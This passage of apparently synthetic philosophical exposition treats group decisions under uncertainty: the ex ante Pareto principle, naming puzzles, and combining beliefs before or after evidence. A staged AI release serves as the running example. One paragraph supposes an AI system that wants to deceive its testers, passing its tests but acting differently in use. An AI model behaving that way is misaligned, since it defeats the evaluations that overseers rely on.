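Adding a state called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what each policy would lead to in that state. A cautious public might assume that waiting would be harmless and that staged release would be as bad as the worst entry in the table, −96. It would then stop firmly preferring staged release once the probability of "anything else" reached about 0.3 percent. With more optimistic assumptions, the extra state would make no difference, so the public's preference depends on which guess it makes.

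People may also agree on the list but disagree about what a policy would do. The developer may think that the first users in a staged release would quickly reveal any flaw, while the public thinks they would miss it. "Staged release of a flawed system" then has two different outcomes, so it is not yet an act in the theory's sense. Splitting the state into one with a flaw that early users would notice and one with a flaw they would miss turns the dispute about the policy into a dispute about probabilities, which the rule can handle.

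Splitting states works only if everybody accepts the new descriptions. Some people worry that an advanced AI system might want to deceive its testers, and others think it makes no sense to say that software wants anything. The second group may refuse to give a probability to the state "the system wants to deceive its testers", which is different from giving it a probability of zero. Both groups could probably accept a description of behaviour, such as "the system passes its tests but acts differently in use". A group should therefore write its list of states together, in observable terms, before anyone gives a probability, and check its agreements again whenever somebody adds to the list.

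### A settled list of people

The unambiguous Pareto principle is about everyone's preferences, so the group has to know who everyone is. In *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), the philosopher Anna Mahtani argued that problems arise even with a fixed group of people, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. "Ex ante" means judging a policy by what each person can expect before the uncertainty is resolved.

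*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* explains the argument with a doctor who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, half a dose is worth 4, and getting none is worth 0. The receptionist says a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will come later. The doctor knows these are the same two patients but has no idea which is which. She can give the whole dose to whoever came first or split it between them.

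| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the doctor thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, both have better prospects under "first come, first served". If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, one gains from that policy and the other loses. The patients, the policies and the doctor's beliefs are the same in both cases.

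Mahtani thinks that no rule for excluding the less natural descriptions can be justified. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa, and we define "Frank" as Chris if it landed heads and as Dom if it landed tails. Somebody who has seen the coin could show us photographs of Frank and tell us about his life, and we might soon know him better than we know Chris or Dom, even though the name seems artificial. Choosing which descriptions matter would also be a moral choice, and the Pareto principle was supposed to require only concern for each person.

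One of the two obvious ways to complete the principle is to say that a policy is better for everyone if it gives everyone better prospects under at least one way of describing the people. This amounts to utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die but we don't know the result. We can use the result to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to fit any of the six people. Under each description, the expected amount is 2, the average. A policy with a larger total therefore gives everyone better prospects under these descriptions, however unequally it treats the people themselves.

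Mahtani instead requires the policy to be better under every way of describing the people, a condition philosophers call *supervaluationist*. The doctor's two policies are then unranked. Bovens objects in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) that this would weaken the case for fair lotteries. Suppose half a dose does almost no good, and the doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets the full dose. Alice and Belinda both prefer the coin toss to splitting the dose. But we can call the winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, and Ms Unlucky would do slightly better with half a dose. Bovens thinks that introducing two new names shouldn't remove the moral support for the coin toss.

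Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, is less worried by the puzzle. He compares it to a familiar one in logic about what we know of people under different names, and expects a similar solution to work. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk published a fuller defence of the principle in 2025. Kowalczyk also notes that a version of the principle based on objective probabilities escapes the puzzle. If Alice is in fact Ms Smith, her objective chance of being Ms Smith is 1 whatever we call her. That version still covers Bovens's lottery, since Alice has a one in two chance before the coin is tossed. But it helps little with the AI system, which either already has a flaw or doesn't. The objective probability of a flaw is therefore 1 or 0, and the parties need guidance because they don't know which.

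The rules for belief sets partly avoid the doctor's problem. She works out her patients' prospects from her own beliefs, while the unambiguous Pareto principle uses the preferences people form about their own lives. Alice can say what she wants without anyone choosing a name for her. The puzzle returns when an official speaks for people who haven't been asked, or when we ask how much a unanimous preference should count. Suppose an AI release would benefit 99 of 100 people by 1 unit each and harm the remaining person by 50, and nobody knows who that will be. With a 1% chance of being harmed, each person expects to gain 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units, so all 100 may support the release. But "the person whom the system will harm" is certain to lose 50. A careful group would ask people directly and also consider the prospects of whoever ends up worst off, even though that person can't yet object.

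An AI policy adopted now may affect people for centuries, but future people have no beliefs to report. The intersection rule can formally include them if we treat them as considering every probability plausible. They then don't narrow society's range, and their interests can still have positive weight. Under the convex-hull rule, however, the same assumption would expand society's range to include every probability. A trustee could state a narrower range for them, but it might not overlap with everyone else's. For example, a trustee's range of 0.20 to 0.40 for the flaw would not overlap with the developer's 0.01 to 0.15. It seems better to give future people a taste weight and take the probabilities from present evidence, in line with the separation of ethics from evidence that Pivato and Tchouante recommend.

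Even then, who exists may depend on what happens. If a person exists in some states but not in others, their expected utility is unclear, because calculating it requires a value for the states in which they never exist. One response is to average the well-being of the people who exist in each state, then take the expected value of that average. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) proves that choosing by this value can go against the interests of everyone affected.

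For example, suppose Ann exists for certain, and there is an even chance that nine other people will exist, each with a well-being of 0 whatever we do. One policy gives Ann 10 if the others exist and 0 if they don't. The alternative gives her 4 if she is alone and 0 otherwise. Ann expects 5 from the first policy and 2 from the alternative, and nobody else is affected. But under the first policy her 10 is averaged over ten people, so the expected average is 0.5. Under the alternative it is 2, so the averaging method ranks the alternative higher even though it is worse for Ann.

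Adding up well-being instead of averaging it would give the right answer here, but it would also favour policies because they create more people, and many philosophers reject that implication. No version of the Pareto principle settles that dispute. For now, the rule is safest for choices that don't change who will exist.

### Beliefs that don't change

Agreement can also depend on when the group checks for it. When evidence arrives, a person with a belief set normally applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. The alarm from the earlier example, which is nine times as common for flawed systems as for sound ones, would move the shared range for p from 0.05–0.15 to about 0.32–0.61. With equal weights, staged release is worth 9 − 19p, which is positive at 0.32 and negative at 0.61. Society clearly preferred staged release to waiting before the alarm, but can't rank them afterwards.

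Society is right to hesitate here, because the evidence is bad news. The difficulty is that a group can combine its members' beliefs and then update the result, or let the members update first and then combine their beliefs.

With the convex-hull rule, both orders give the same answer as long as everyone gives the evidence positive probability. Let p and q be two plausible distributions, let E be the evidence, and take an average that puts weight λ on p. After conditioning on E, this average becomes

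**μ p(· | E) + (1 − μ) q(· | E), where μ = λp(E) / (λp(E) + (1 − λ)q(E)).**

The result is still a weighted average of the two updated distributions. As λ goes from 0 to 1, μ does too, so every average of the updated distributions comes from some average of the original ones. The same argument works for any number of distributions. Updating the hull therefore gives exactly the hull of the updated sets.

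Only the weights change, and they shift towards the distribution that made the evidence more likely. This is why, in the earlier example, averaging the precise beliefs 0.02 and 0.20 before the alarm gave a different answer from averaging after it. When the group averages first and then learns of the alarm, the developer's weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.31. A group that updates first and then gives both parties equal weight puts the developer's weight back at 0.50.

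If two parties' sets of acceptable distributions overlap before the evidence, they still overlap afterward, because any distribution both accept remains acceptable to both once they update it. The overlap can also grow, because two different distributions can become the same when the evidence rules out the states on which they differed.

For example, suppose an AI system either is sound, has a flaw that testing will catch, or has a hidden flaw that testing will miss. The developer accepts the first two rows of this table and every average of them. The public accepts the last two rows and every average of those.

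| Accepted by | Sound | Catchable flaw | Hidden flaw | Hidden flaw after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Public only | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The middle row is the only distribution that both parties accept. If society combines their beliefs before the test, it has to use that row, and after a clean test its probability of a hidden flaw is exactly 0.20. If the parties update on the test result first, each has a range from 0.10 to 0.20, and society may use the whole range. The parties had disagreed about how likely a catchable flaw was, which no longer matters after a clean test.

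The policy can depend on whether a society combines its members' beliefs before or after the test. If a release is worthwhile only when the probability of a hidden flaw is below 0.15, a society that combined beliefs before the test would reject the release, while one that waited could leave the question open. Anyone who wants to stop the release therefore has a reason to push for combining beliefs early.

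Combining beliefs before the test respects the parties' agreements about plans and bets that depend on its result, as the unambiguous Pareto principle requires. A society that planned to use a probability of 0.15 after a clean test would have to start from a distribution that at least one party rejects. By the theorem behind the intersection rule, it would then violate some agreement that both parties held before the test. Updating the overlap of their pre-test beliefs avoids this. It also satisfies the principle after the test, because the result always lies within both parties' updated ranges.

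But a group cannot always combine its beliefs before the test. If the developer were certain of the first row and the public were certain of the last, they would have no belief in common, and society would have to exclude one of them. After a clean test, they would agree completely. So a group whose ranges overlap should combine them first and then update the result. If the ranges don't overlap and the group can afford the test, it should wait for the test before deciding to give anyone's interests no weight.
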